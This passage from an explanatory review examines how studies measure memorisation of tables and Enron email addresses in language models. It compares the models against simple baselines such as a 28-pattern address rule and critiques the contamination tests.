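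Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, tried to measure the benefit of earlier exposure. They asked Google's Gemini to name 20 public tables, on the reasoning that a model would name tables that were common in its training data. They also generated nine artificial tables that no model could have seen. Five language models filled missing cells in the public tables, and the two best, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then did the same for the artificial ones. The researchers measured the typical size of the error relative to the range of each column, so lower is better. These are the averages for cells removed completely at random:

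| Method | Public tables, 10% of cells missing | Artificial tables, all missing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.172 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MICE, a standard statistical method | 0.212 | 0.169 |

The language models beat the older methods on the public tables and lost to them on the artificial ones. Memorisation could explain this, but general knowledge could explain it equally well. A model that has learned how age relates to blood pressure can use this in any medical table, while the columns of an artificial table have no meaning. On the well-known Wisconsin breast cancer table, however, no language model beat the older methods in any of the nine set-ups, which Mangussi and colleagues attribute to the table's many columns. A better control than the artificial tables would be a real table on a similar subject that nobody had published before the models'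 training ended.

The prompts contained no worked examples, but each included a block of up to 40 rows with most cells filled in. The models could see typical values and copy from neighbouring rows, as they could with examples. The prompts also named the public tables, which might help a model recall them.

Here too, the models did not always attempt the task. Given only a task description, some explained how to fill the gaps instead of filling them. Strict rules about the output mostly fixed this, but GPT-4.1 Nano still failed to return usable values in about 15 per cent of cases on the artificial tables.

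### Example rows that reappear in generated data

Copying from a prompt can also be a privacy problem. Hospitals and banks may want to share artificial rows that resemble their records without exposing real people. One way to make these rows is to show a language model some real ones and ask for more. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider who sees only the artificial rows can tell which real rows were in the prompt.

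The researchers drew 32, 64 or 128 example rows from each of 35 public tables. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables, each generated as many new rows as they had received. The prompt for the two language models asked for realistic rows with as much diversity as possible. The researchers then wrote the generated rows, the example rows and an equal number of held-out rows from the same table as strings of characters. For each example and held-out row, they counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn it into one of the generated rows. A very small number suggests that the model had copied the row.

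The result is an AUC, the probability that a random example row looks more copied than a random held-out row. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | All runs | 20 runs with the highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 |

On average the attack worked only a little better than guessing, but on some tables it was almost perfect. In the 20 runs where it worked best on Llama, it could identify an average of 64 per cent of the example rows without wrongly flagging any held-out row. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.60 is weaker evidence, because the best 20 of about 300 runs would score above 0.5 by luck alone.

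Fewer examples led to more copying. Llama's average AUC was 0.67 with 32 rows and 0.60 with 128. Ward and colleagues also suggest that larger models copy more, but three models are too few to show this, and TabPFN-v2, which they describe as lightweight, copied more than GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers describe the copied rows as memorised, but a model could have copied them from the prompt. The held-out rows help distinguish memorisation from copying. If Llama had memorised a public table in training, it should have been about as likely to reproduce the held-out rows as the examples, so the difference between the two reproduction rates measures copying from the prompt.

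Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the rows, which stores information in the weights. The attack was usually weaker on these models, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.65 for most language models. Differential privacy can limit what this training stores, but it doesn't protect rows in a prompt, because prompting involves no training.

A test for memorised training data needs matched controls, and the examples should include neither the tested rows nor the missing values. If a prompt for an LG product has an example row containing "LG Electronics" and the model gives that answer, the tester can remove the row and run the prompt again. If the model now answers "LG", it had copied the name from the example. The tester can also replace the name in the example with an invented one and see whether the model repeats it.

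Examples from a different table, such as those Bordt and colleagues gave to chat models, avoid the problem. A model that has memorised the table should be able to reproduce the spelling of its manufacturers' names without examples from it.

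## Email addresses from the Enron corpus

Example email addresses in a prompt can reveal a company's address format, just as an example row can reveal the spelling "LG Electronics". If two employees have addresses made of an initial and a surname, a third probably does too. A model that produces the third address may have memorised it or worked it out from the format in the prompt. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) measures how often models recover real addresses and compares them with a simple rule that has no memory.

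### The addresses and the prompts

The Enron corpus is a public collection of more than 600,000 emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company, from the years before the company collapsed. It is part of the Pile, a large public text collection that developers used to train the GPT-Neo base models. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

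They extracted email addresses from the messages and matched them to their owners' names. They left out Enron's own addresses, which any model could guess because nearly all consist of a first name, a dot and a surname. They also dropped addresses whose domain (the part after the @) occurred fewer than three times, since some prompts needed several addresses from one domain. This left 3,238 pairs of a name and an address.

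A few-shot prompt listed other people's names and addresses before the name in question. With invented people, a 2-shot prompt looks like this:

```
the email address of Ann Cole is acole@example.com; the email address of Raj Mehta is rmehta@example.com; the email address of Lena Fox is
```

In the known-domain condition, all the examples came from the same domain as the missing address, while in the unknown-domain condition they were random pairs. The zero-shot prompt for a known domain named the domain but used a placeholder for a person's details. The models continued each prompt by greedy decoding, and the first address in the output counted as the answer.

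### A rule that beats the model

The rule uses 28 common patterns for turning a name into the local part of an address (the part before the @). For "Lena Fox", these give lfox, lena.fox, foxl and fox, among others. Without examples, the rule always uses the first initial and surname. With examples, it identifies the pattern behind each example address, discards patterns that do not fit the number of names the person has, and applies the most frequent of the rest. If none fits, it uses the first initial and surname. It then adds the known domain.

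These are the percentages of addresses that each system got completely right when the domain was known:

| Examples | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 16.55 | 11.77 | 15.75 |
| 1 | 14.14 | 30.17 | 30.54 | 42.90 |
| 2 | 19.95 | 33.51 | 35.73 | 45.46 |
| 5 | 21.28 | 35.05 | 37.06 | 46.85 |

The largest model's score more than tripled with five examples, but this does not by itself show that the model extracted private data. The rule gained even more from the same examples, and because it has no data from the Enron corpus, its entire gain came from the prompt. Both systems made most of their gain with the first example, which is often enough to show how a company forms its addresses.

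The answers also point to the same explanation. With five examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model got 1,200 addresses right, and all but 17 of them followed one of the 28 patterns. Those 17, about 0.5 per cent of the addresses tested, are the hardest to explain without memorisation.

Of the 819 additional correct answers with five examples, about 190 came from copying the domain in the prompt, and the rest from better local parts. In the zero-shot condition, the model produced 571 correct local parts but only 381 correct addresses, so it gave the wrong domain 190 times although the prompt contained the right one. With five examples, it made this mistake twice.

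Frequency in the training data also helps to show whether the model recalled an address, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The median address in the test occurred six times in the corpus. The median was seven for addresses that the model got right with five same-domain examples, and 30 for those it got right when given 200 tokens of the original email instead. The model seems to have relied on memory much more with the original email than with the examples.

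Because the rule scored higher, the model's score of 37 per cent on this test is no evidence of memorisation. The model may still have memorised some of its 1,183 pattern-following answers, and the totals do not show how often it was right where the rule was wrong.

### Prompts that give less away

The 2.7-billion-parameter model did far worse when the prompt did not reveal the domain:

| Prompt | Correct | Per cent | Correct and outside the 28 patterns |
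|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Name after five random examples | 19 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Name in a copy of an email header | 40 | 1.24 | 4 |
| 200 tokens of the original email | 285 | 8.80 | 42 |
| Name after five examples from the same domain | 1,200 | 37.06 | 17 |

Five random examples demonstrate the task just as well as five from the same company. If the model had stored these addresses and only needed to be shown what to do, random examples should have helped a great deal. They raised the score only from one address to 19, and all 19 followed a standard pattern. The model may have copied the domain in some of those cases, because a random example can happen to come from the right one. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) found only 404 domains in a version of the dataset with 3,333 people, and 30 of those domains covered about 45 per cent of the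 people. It describes recovering an address as "almost a trivial task" once the domain is known. Its own tests kept one person per domain, so no example could reveal the domain of the address under test.

The header prompt contained no examples. It imitated the lines that mail programs insert above a forwarded message, with the person's name after "From:" and an opening bracket where the address would follow. This layout occurs often in the corpus. A shorter version without the "Original Message" line contained the same name but produced no correct answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly continued memorised sequences and only weakly associated names with addresses.

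A control test used an equal number of Enron addresses that were not in the training data. With the header prompt, the model produced about six of these correctly (0.19 per cent), compared with 40 of the addresses in the training data. Guessing therefore probably explains about six of the 40, although the domains in one set may have been easier to guess than those in the other. Only four of the 40 were outside the standard patterns, so most of the addresses that the model seems to have memorised were ordinary, and counting only the unusual ones gives a conservative estimate of memorisation. The paper gives no score on unseen addresses for the known-domain prompts, so the number of memorised addresses among the 1,200 remains unknown.

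The original email text gave the strongest evidence of memory. With it, the model recovered 285 addresses, about one in seven of which was outside the patterns. The few-shot prompt recovered more addresses, but only one in 70 was outside the patterns. The original text can also contain clues to the address, however. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each address already appeared in the prompt as an unbroken run of characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the text before addresses in the Enron corpus, GPT-J recovered 333 of them. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the ones it missed. The overlap came mainly from names of people and organisations.

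Luo and colleagues also tested multilingual models on addresses from web pages in 32 languages. At each level of overlap, the models recovered addresses that were absent from their training data about as often as those that were present. With little overlap, they recovered almost none. The researchers conclude that earlier studies mistook inference for memorisation. Their conclusion is convincing for the web data but less so for Enron, where Huang and colleagues found a clear difference between seen and unseen addresses. Enron addresses recur often in the corpus, which may have made them easier to memorise. Counting only low-overlap answers also excludes memorised addresses that resemble their owners' names.

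Phone numbers avoid much of this difficulty, since a name gives no hint of the digits. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models of up to 20 billion parameters for the phone numbers of people in the Enron emails. Given only "call", the person's name and "at", the largest model got 25 of 3,101 right (0.81 per cent), a low score but one that would be very hard to reach by guessing. With the header prompt, the same model recovered 109 of 3,294 email addresses, four times the rate, but some of those would have been guessable.

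### The same test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, researchers repeated the test with about 3,300 Enron pairs and the same prompts. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data of either model, so the researchers assumed that the Enron emails were in it. They report these percentages of correct addresses for the plain-sentence prompt with a known domain, shown here beside GPT-Neo and the rule from Huang and colleagues' slightly smaller set:

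| Examples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 18.80 | 11.77 | 15.75 |
| 1 | 7.48 | 31.88 | 30.54 | 42.90 |
| 5 | 27.72 | 48.19 | 37.06 | 46.85 |

The researchers interpret the rise as increasing leakage of training data, and suggest that GPT-4 leaked more than GPT-Neo partly because larger models memorise more. They did not test a rule for guessing addresses on their own pairs. GPT-4's best score is 1.3 percentage points, or about 44 addresses, higher than the score of Huang and colleagues' rule. Even a larger lead would be weak evidence of memorisation, because GPT-4 may be better at guessing than the rule. For instance, it could guess that someone called William uses "bill" in an address, which the rule's 28 patterns do not cover.

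GPT-3.5's low scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It tended to answer the plain sentence with "unknown" or "unavailable". With the prompt "name: …, email:", it scored 5.01 per cent without examples and 44.04 per cent with five. Its gain in the table therefore came partly from attempting the task at all and partly from seeing the format of the addresses.

When the examples came from other domains, neither model got more than 0.52 per cent of the addresses right with any of the four prompt wordings. With five examples and the plain-sentence wording, GPT-4 still got 20.67 per cent of the local parts right. The researchers treat this as memorisation of local parts. But Huang and colleagues' rule got 15.75 per cent right by always choosing the first initial and surname, so much of GPT-4's score could come from guessing the same few formats.

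GPT-4's share of correct local parts rose to 48.25 per cent with examples from the correct domain. *DecodingTrust* suggests that the domain may help the model to retrieve the right memory. However, the rule's score rose by a similar amount, from 15.75 to 46.85 per cent, and the rule has no memorised data. Examples from one company show how that company forms its addresses, which is enough to explain the improvement. The few-shot results establish that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can infer address formats from a prompt, but they cannot establish that either model trained on the Enron emails.

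The tests with original email text are more informative. Given the 200 tokens before each address, GPT-3.5 recovered 5.23 per cent of the addresses and GPT-4 3.19 per cent, both less than GPT-Neo's 8.80 per cent. The chat models sometimes replied that the text did not contain enough information, so these scores may understate what they had memorised. But some correct answers may have been guessed from an address pattern or from the text, and the results do not separate these from the rest.

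### Addresses generated without a name

Another way to avoid clues is to leave the name out. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject were blank. On average over three runs, the output contained 374 different addresses that occur in the Enron emails. They counted only addresses found in those emails, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

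Checking against the corpus removes invented addresses but not lucky guesses. Enron's own addresses follow one pattern, so a model can sometimes produce a real one by combining a common first name and surname. If the 374 include Enron addresses, some may be guesses. The count could be compared with the number of matches a simple program gets by generating the same number of addresses from common names.

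Makhlouf and colleagues also used probabilities to look for memorised details. For each real address, phone number or name, they generated 500 random alternatives in the same format, and GPT-Neo 2.7B scored all 501 candidates after the 80 characters that preceded the real one in the email. They converted the real candidate's rank into a measure called exposure:

```
exposure = log2(501) − log2(rank)
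```

If the real candidate ranks first, its exposure is at the maximum, about 8.97 bits. If it ranks 50th, the exposure is about 3.3 bits, and if it ranks last, it is 0. Real candidates tended to have higher probabilities than the random ones.

For phone numbers, this comparison is reasonable, although a familiar area code could still favour the real number. For email addresses, it has the same weakness as the few-shot test. A real address usually resembles its owner's name, which often appears just before it, so a model could rank it above random addresses without having memorised it. The emails also came from the validation part of the dataset, which developers normally keep out of training, so some of the addresses may not have been in the training data.

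A stricter test would use the 28 patterns to build the alternatives. For the invented Lena Fox, the candidates would be lfox, lena.fox, foxl and the other plausible forms at the same domain. If a model consistently ranked the real address above these without any examples from the company, a general bias towards name-like addresses could not explain the result. A bias towards common formats still could, so the tester would have to run the same comparison on people whose addresses were not in the model's training data.

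## Reproducing well-known datasets row by row

A model can often guess an email address from its owner's name, but not a patient's exact blood sugar or a ship passenger's ticket number. Public tables contain many such values, so reproducing their rows exactly is stronger evidence of memorisation than reproducing an email address. Bordt and colleagues described four tests of this kind in a 2023 workshop paper, and their 2024 paper adds newer tables and open models. They also released the tests as a Python package, tabmemcheck.

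The workshop paper separates memorisation from knowledge and learning. A model knows a table if it can give facts about it, such as the column names. It has learned from the table if it has picked up how the columns depend on each other and could make up realistic rows. It has memorised the table if it can give details of the real rows that it could not find out by drawing new rows from the same population, such as a measurement to the last decimal place.

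### The four tests

| Test | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first few lines of the CSV file | The lines that follow |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row |
| Feature completion | A row without its value in one column, where values rarely repeat | The missing value |
| First token | The same prompt as in row completion | The first token of the next row |

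The model answers at temperature 0, and its answer counts only if it matches the file exactly. In the header test, the model has to get at least the next row right.

Chat models tend to comment on a file instead of continuing it, so Bordt and colleagues gave them worked examples. One example in the header test is the start of the Iris file, cut off mid-word at "Iris-s", and its answer continues with "etosa" and the next rows. Another is the start of California Housing, a table of housing districts, cut off mid-number after "3.", and its answer begins with "8462". These breaks show the model that it must resume at the exact character, with no greeting or comment.

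The tested file breaks off in the same way. The prompt gives the start of Adult, a table of people's incomes from US census data, up to "Handlers-cleane", and the model continues with "rs" and the rows that follow. In one run, GPT-4 reproduced the next seven rows without an error.

Few-shot examples also helped models list a table's column names. FICO is a table of credit data that people can download only after signing an agreement. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 answered that it did not know the column names and had never seen the table. Bordt and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the column names of five other tables, followed by the first column name of FICO, and both models listed the rest. The examples contained nothing about FICO, so the remaining names must have come from the weights. A model's answers about its training data are therefore poor evidence of what that data contained.

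### Where the worked examples come from

Bordt and colleagues call it zero-knowledge prompting when the examples in a prompt come only from other tables, which the model is known to have seen. If the tested table normally supplies examples for their sampling prompts, they take those examples from a different table instead.

Of the four tests, only the header test works this way. The prompts printed in the workshop paper show that the other three tests take their examples from the tested table itself. For row completion on Titanic, a list of the ship's passengers, each example consists of 15 consecutive rows and the row after them. The first-token test uses the same prompt. For feature completion on Adult, the prompt contains five other rows of the table with their correct values in the missing column. The prompts probably did not change in the 2024 paper, since it gives identical counts for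 the tables that both papers cover. Users of tabmemcheck can check this by making it print its prompts.

Using rows of the tested table as examples matters less than it might seem, because a row completion prompt has to contain such rows anyway. Additional rows can show the model typical values and any pattern in the file. In Titanic, the passenger numbers count upwards, so a model can work out that 628 follows 627, but the earlier rows give no hint of that passenger's name or fare. In Adult, the missing column is "fnlwgt", a statistical weight almost unrelated to the other columns, and the five examples show little more than that the answer is a long whole number.

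Examples from the same file are riskier when the table is small. A prompt with five examples of 16 rows each, plus the 15 rows before the missing one, would hold up to 95 of the 150 rows of Iris. One of the examples could contain the missing row, preceded by the same rows as in the test, and an induction head could then copy it. For GPT-4 and Iris, however, there is better evidence of memorisation, because Bordt and colleagues report that GPT-4 can generate the whole file from its first few lines.

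### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced

These are the numbers of rows and single values that each model got exactly right:

| Table | Rows, GPT-3.5 | Rows, GPT-4 | Values, GPT-3.5 | Values, GPT-4 | Column for the value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 | Passenger's name |
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | – | – | None suitable |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 | Malic acid |
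| Diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 | Family history score |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | Statistical weight |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 | Median income |
| FICO | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 | Months since oldest account |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 | Passenger's name |

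GPT-4 correctly completed 89 per cent of the Titanic rows, including names, ticket numbers and fares. On Diabetes, it got only 32 per cent of the rows right, but 97 per cent of the family history scores. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5, at 7 and 95 per cent.

In feature completion, the other values in the row identify the patient and the model only has to supply one more number, whereas in row completion it must remember which patient comes next in the file and get all nine values right. GPT-3.5 could supply nearly every family history score in the table, but a tester who ran only row completion would find 18 correct rows, which Bordt and colleagues classify as an ambiguous result.

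In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues gave the models example rows from other tables and asked for random rows of Diabetes, without showing them any real Diabetes rows. More than half of each model's rows were exact copies of real patients' rows. The models could learn only the task from these examples, so the copies are strong evidence of memorisation.

On Adult, by contrast, both models reproduced the start of the file but could not complete any random row. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because data scientists often publish notebooks that print the first few rows of a table. Web searches often find the first rows of these files but not rows further down. The models probably saw the start of Adult far more often than the rest. In a smaller run of feature completion on Adult, GPT-4's wrong answers included 234721 and 209642, each more than once. These are the weights in the fourth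 and eighth rows of the file, so the model seems to have repeated values from the few rows it had memorised.

A passed header test therefore shows only that the model memorised the table's first rows. California Housing gave the same result as Adult.

The 2024 paper also covers tables that were not available online before 2022. They include Spaceship Titanic, an invented passenger list from a 2022 competition, and ACS Income, which researchers built from the 2022 American Community Survey to resemble Adult. Neither model reproduced the start of any of these tables. GPT-4 continued the ACS Income file with eight more rows, but the next row was wrong. Adult and ACS Income contain similar data in a similar form, so general knowledge of incomes does not easily explain the different results. Each model guessed 2 of 25 occupations in ACS Income correctly, and testers can expect about as many lucky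 guesses on a similar table.

Later versions of a model can also be trained on newer data. A newer GPT-4, with training data up to December 2023, could give the column names and typical values of Spaceship Titanic but showed no sign of having memorised its rows.

### How to read the scores

The same number of correct rows can mean very different things in two tables, depending on their entropy, a measure of how hard the values are to predict. The tabmemcheck documentation on PyPI, *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, warns that no general ratio of correct rows proves memorisation. Bordt and colleagues judged each result by hand, considering both the counts and the structure of the table.

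Iris contains near-duplicate rows, so either memorisation or prediction could explain GPT-3.5's 35 correct rows out of 136, but GPT-4's 125 are far more than prediction could explain. Adult also has low entropy, apart from its weight column. The rows GPT-3.5 generated for Adult matched their closest real row on an average of 13.3 of the 15 values. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because real rows match their closest neighbour on an average of 12.7 values, and none of GPT-3.5's rows was an exact copy.

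Repeated rows can produce a false positive, as they did in FICO. GPT-4 completed one row correctly in a run of 25, but that row was one of many that consist almost entirely of the number −9. GPT-4's 14 correct values in the FICO column may have the same explanation, because the other cells in such a row reveal the missing value. Those 14 values make up 5.6 per cent of the test, and duplicates make up 5.61 per cent of the table.

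The first-token test needs a baseline, because many rows start with the same token:

| Table | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best score without memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Adult | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FICO | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The baseline is the best result from three methods: always choosing the most common first token, and two standard statistical models that predict the token from the rows before it. The rows of Adult are in random order, so no model can beat the most common token unless it has seen the file. GPT-4 got 68 of 250 tokens right on Adult, and the baseline would get about 65. Chance alone can move such a count by about seven in either direction, so the lead of three could easily be luck. On Diabetes, GPT-4 got 95 right and the baseline would get about 63, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

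The test does not work on every table. Titanic rows begin with the passenger number, which counts upwards, so a model can predict it without having memorised the table. For Wine and California Housing, the baseline is already 95 per cent, so a model that had memorised the table could score only slightly higher.

In the header test, Bordt and colleagues give a model four attempts, cutting the file in its second, fourth, sixth and eighth rows, and keep the best completion. This makes lucky passes more likely: a model with a 5 per cent chance of guessing the next row at each cut would pass about 19 per cent of the time. In practice, the models reproduced either many rows or none, so luck probably did not decide any of the results. Luck could decide the result for a table with very repetitive rows, so the tester should give an unseen table the same four attempts.

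Failed tests are harder to interpret than passed ones. Bordt and colleagues argue that their tests have high significance, meaning a pass is strong evidence of memorisation, but that nobody knows their power, the chance that they detect a table the model has memorised. A cross in the workshop paper's results table means "evidence of absence", while in the 2024 paper it means "no evidence of memorization". The later wording is right because the tests' power is unknown.

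The number of questions also affects a test's power. If a model had memorised 5 per cent of a table's rows, a test of 25 random rows would miss all of them about 28 per cent of the time, while a test of 250 would almost never do so. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024), a study of decision trees written by language models, used tabmemcheck on 13 public tables with 25 rows or values per test. The researchers found evidence of knowledge for 54 per cent of the tables and of partial memorisation for 62 per cent, in at least one model.

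### Open models

Bordt and colleagues also gave the header and row completion tests to five open models. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B reproduced the start of Titanic, Adult and Diabetes. OLMo 7B, the smallest, did not reproduce the start of Adult or Diabetes, and its result on Titanic was ambiguous.

Random rows were much harder. All five models passed row completion on Iris, but only Gemma 2 passed on Titanic, where Llama 3.1 405B's result was ambiguous. None passed on Adult, Diabetes or Wine. Size alone does not explain these results, since Gemma 2 is the second-smallest of the five. The models' training data may have contained different numbers of copies of Titanic, or the examples may have worked better with some models.

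Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated all four tests on six open models. The numbers of Iris rows completed, out of 250 attempts, varied widely:

| Model | Correct Iris rows |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52 |
| Qwen 7B | 109 |
| Llama 8B | 5 |
| Qwen 14B | 1 |
| Qwen 32B | 182 |
| GPT-OSS | 48 |

No model completed a row of Adult, and none completed more than 12 rows of Titanic. Silvestri and colleagues conclude that the tests are too coarse. They find it implausible that the models were never trained on such popular tables, and they object that the tests don't specify how many correct rows indicate contamination.

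Some of these results suggest a problem with the replication itself. Every model scored 0 of 250 on the first-token test, including on Iris. Yet Qwen 32B completed 182 whole rows of Iris, which requires getting their first tokens right. On Adult, a model that always gave the most common token would be right about a quarter of the time. The zeros probably come from the way the answers were collected or scored. Qwen 14B's single correct row is also odd, since both the smaller and the larger Qwen model did far better. The examples in the prompt may not have got the 14B model to attempt the task.

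### Multiple-choice questions instead of completions

Silvestri and colleagues propose multiple-choice questions, which need no worked examples. The prompt names the table, shows a row with some values hidden and offers five possible answers. One Iris question asks for the sepal length of a setosa flower whose other measurements are 3.3, 1.7 and 0.5, and the options are 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0. Another type of question shows five complete rows and asks which of them is in the table. The model can reason before it answers. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

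The researchers also asked the models the same questions about altered versions of each table. In the resampled version, they drew each column's values separately, which keeps the typical values but not the real rows. In the hidden-names version, they replaced column names and categories with codes and left the table's name out of the prompt. In a third version, they swapped the values within each column. If a model does better on the real table than on the altered ones, it may have seen the original.

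These are Llama 70B's scores for filling in missing values:

| Table | Real | Resampled | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Titanic | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Iris | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Credit | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Artificial table | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Silvestri and colleagues count a table as contaminated if a model does significantly better than random guessing on the real version. By this rule, all six models they classified were contaminated with Adult and Titanic, five with Credit (a table of credit card clients) and four with Iris. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of contamination. The researchers found none for Diabetes or three other public tables.

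This rule counts too much as contamination. Llama 70B correctly answered 57 per cent of the questions on the resampled Adult table, whose rows it cannot have memorised because the researchers had just created them. It could have used general knowledge of which values are common, because the wrong options are drawn from the list of values in a column, where rare values are as likely to be picked as common ones. Silvestri and colleagues built two baselines that choose an option by how common its values are. No model did significantly better than these baselines on Adult, but several did on Titanic and Iris, so the evidence of contamination is stronger for those two datasets.

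Even that result does not prove that a model remembers rows. In the Iris question above, anyone who knows that setosa sepals are about five centimetres long can rule out three of the five options. Questions about complete rows can also reveal the answer. In one question on Adult, all five people have a bachelor's degree, which Adult always codes as education level 13. Only one option has a 13, so a model could find the real row by checking which one is consistent. This may also be why the questions often became easier when the researchers changed more values in the false rows, since each change can introduce another contradiction.

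On Credit, Llama 70B did much better with hidden names than with real ones, which memory of the named table cannot explain. The model could probably deduce the answers from the other numbers in the row.

The artificial table was meant to check for false positives, and it produced none. But its columns have no meaning, so a model can't use general knowledge to guess its values. A recent real table, such as ACS Income as a counterpart to Adult, would show how high a model can score on familiar kinds of data that it has never seen.

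The multiple-choice questions can also miss memorised data. Llama 3 70B reproduced the start of Diabetes in Bordt and colleagues' header test, but Silvestri and colleagues found no contamination of Diabetes in their Llama 70B, which may be a different version. Their questions tend to use rows with unusual combinations of values, so a model that has memorised only the first rows of a file would fail most of them. Silvestri and colleagues stress that their method can show contamination but cannot rule it out.

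### Fifteen models on nine tables

*Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) compares 15 models on seven popular tables, Spaceship Titanic, and a thyroid cancer table released after all the models were trained. Three of the pass-or-fail tests check knowledge, such as the list of column names, and six check memorisation.

Several of the memorisation tests put four complete rows of the tested table in the prompt. In one of them, the model must supply the last three values of a fifth row. Ronval and colleagues draw all five rows at random instead of taking consecutive ones, so the model cannot use the order of the file. But the last three columns of the Adult dataset are weekly hours, country and income, and many rows end with 40, United-States and an income of at most $50,000, so a model could pass this test by guessing these values.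 The researchers note that the difficulty depends on how many values a column can take.

A program grades the answers. If the expected answer contains words that are not in an English dictionary, such as "fnlwgt", a response needs to include only one of them to pass. Otherwise, it must include every expected word. This makes it easy to test many models, but the grades don't distinguish lucky completions from remembered ones.

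Ronval and colleagues' contamination score runs from 0 to 1 and covers both knowledge and memorisation. Gemini 1.0 scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.59, GPT-4 0.57, Llama 3 0.51, GPT-J 0.17 and T0, an older open model, 0.01. They conclude that larger and more closed models are more contaminated. However, the larger models in their sample also tend to be the more closed ones, and the score also depends on how well each model handles the prompts. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information where Gemini 1.0 had answered, and Gemma 2 sometimes wrote code instead of naming the table. The researchers treat such failures as possible false negatives.

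They also asked each model whether a row was original or had one value swapped with that of another row. The prompt contained one example of each kind, and guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 1.5 scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.60 and GPT-4 0.59. Gemini 1.0 had the highest contamination score but got only 0.51, so the two measures rank the models differently. A model may also detect a swapped value without having seen the table, because the value can be implausible in its new row. No model showed knowledge of the thyroid table, which suggests that the knowledge tests rarely give false alarms.

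### Checks that depend less on the prompt

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it directly. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on about four million tables. They looked for copies of the ten evaluation tables on which the model did best, searching for distinctive names and identification numbers, the same combinations of values under other column names, and related facts that could reveal an answer, such as the weekday of a date.

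A search of the training data found a table on women's employment in the United States whose test rows appeared there word for word. Other leaks were less obvious, because the same record can occur under slightly different column names. A search for identical rows would miss these, and a test that requires an exact match with one CSV file could too. The search covered only the most successful tables, so it does not show how common contamination is in the other 155. Nor can it be done for models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not released their training data.

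Capano and Böhler, in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, change the prompt instead. They study models built for tables, which normally make predictions from the rows in their prompt. Their method, ICLMEM, uses a multiple-choice prompt with every useful pattern removed, so that the model has to rely on its weights. They also fine-tune the models, so they know exactly which rows are in the training data. A tester could improve row completion in a similar way by filling the example rows with random values in the correct format. These rows would still show a chat model how to continue a file, but would give it no information about the table's contents.

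## Predicting labels in memorised and new tables

People usually give a language model a table to get a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes. A model that recalls a row together with its label can answer correctly without predicting anything. In the second half of their paper, Bordt and colleagues measured how much this raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores still show how memorisation can distort an evaluation but don't indicate what current models can do.

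The researchers used ten tables. Their row-by-row tests had found memorisation in Titanic, Diabetes, Wine, Iris and only the first rows of Adult. The tests had found none in Spaceship Titanic, FICO, ACS Income, ACS Travel (from the same 2022 survey as ACS Income) or ICU, a table of 102 hospital patients that the researchers compiled. These five count as new, although the newer GPT-4 that made the predictions had already learned the columns of Spaceship Titanic.

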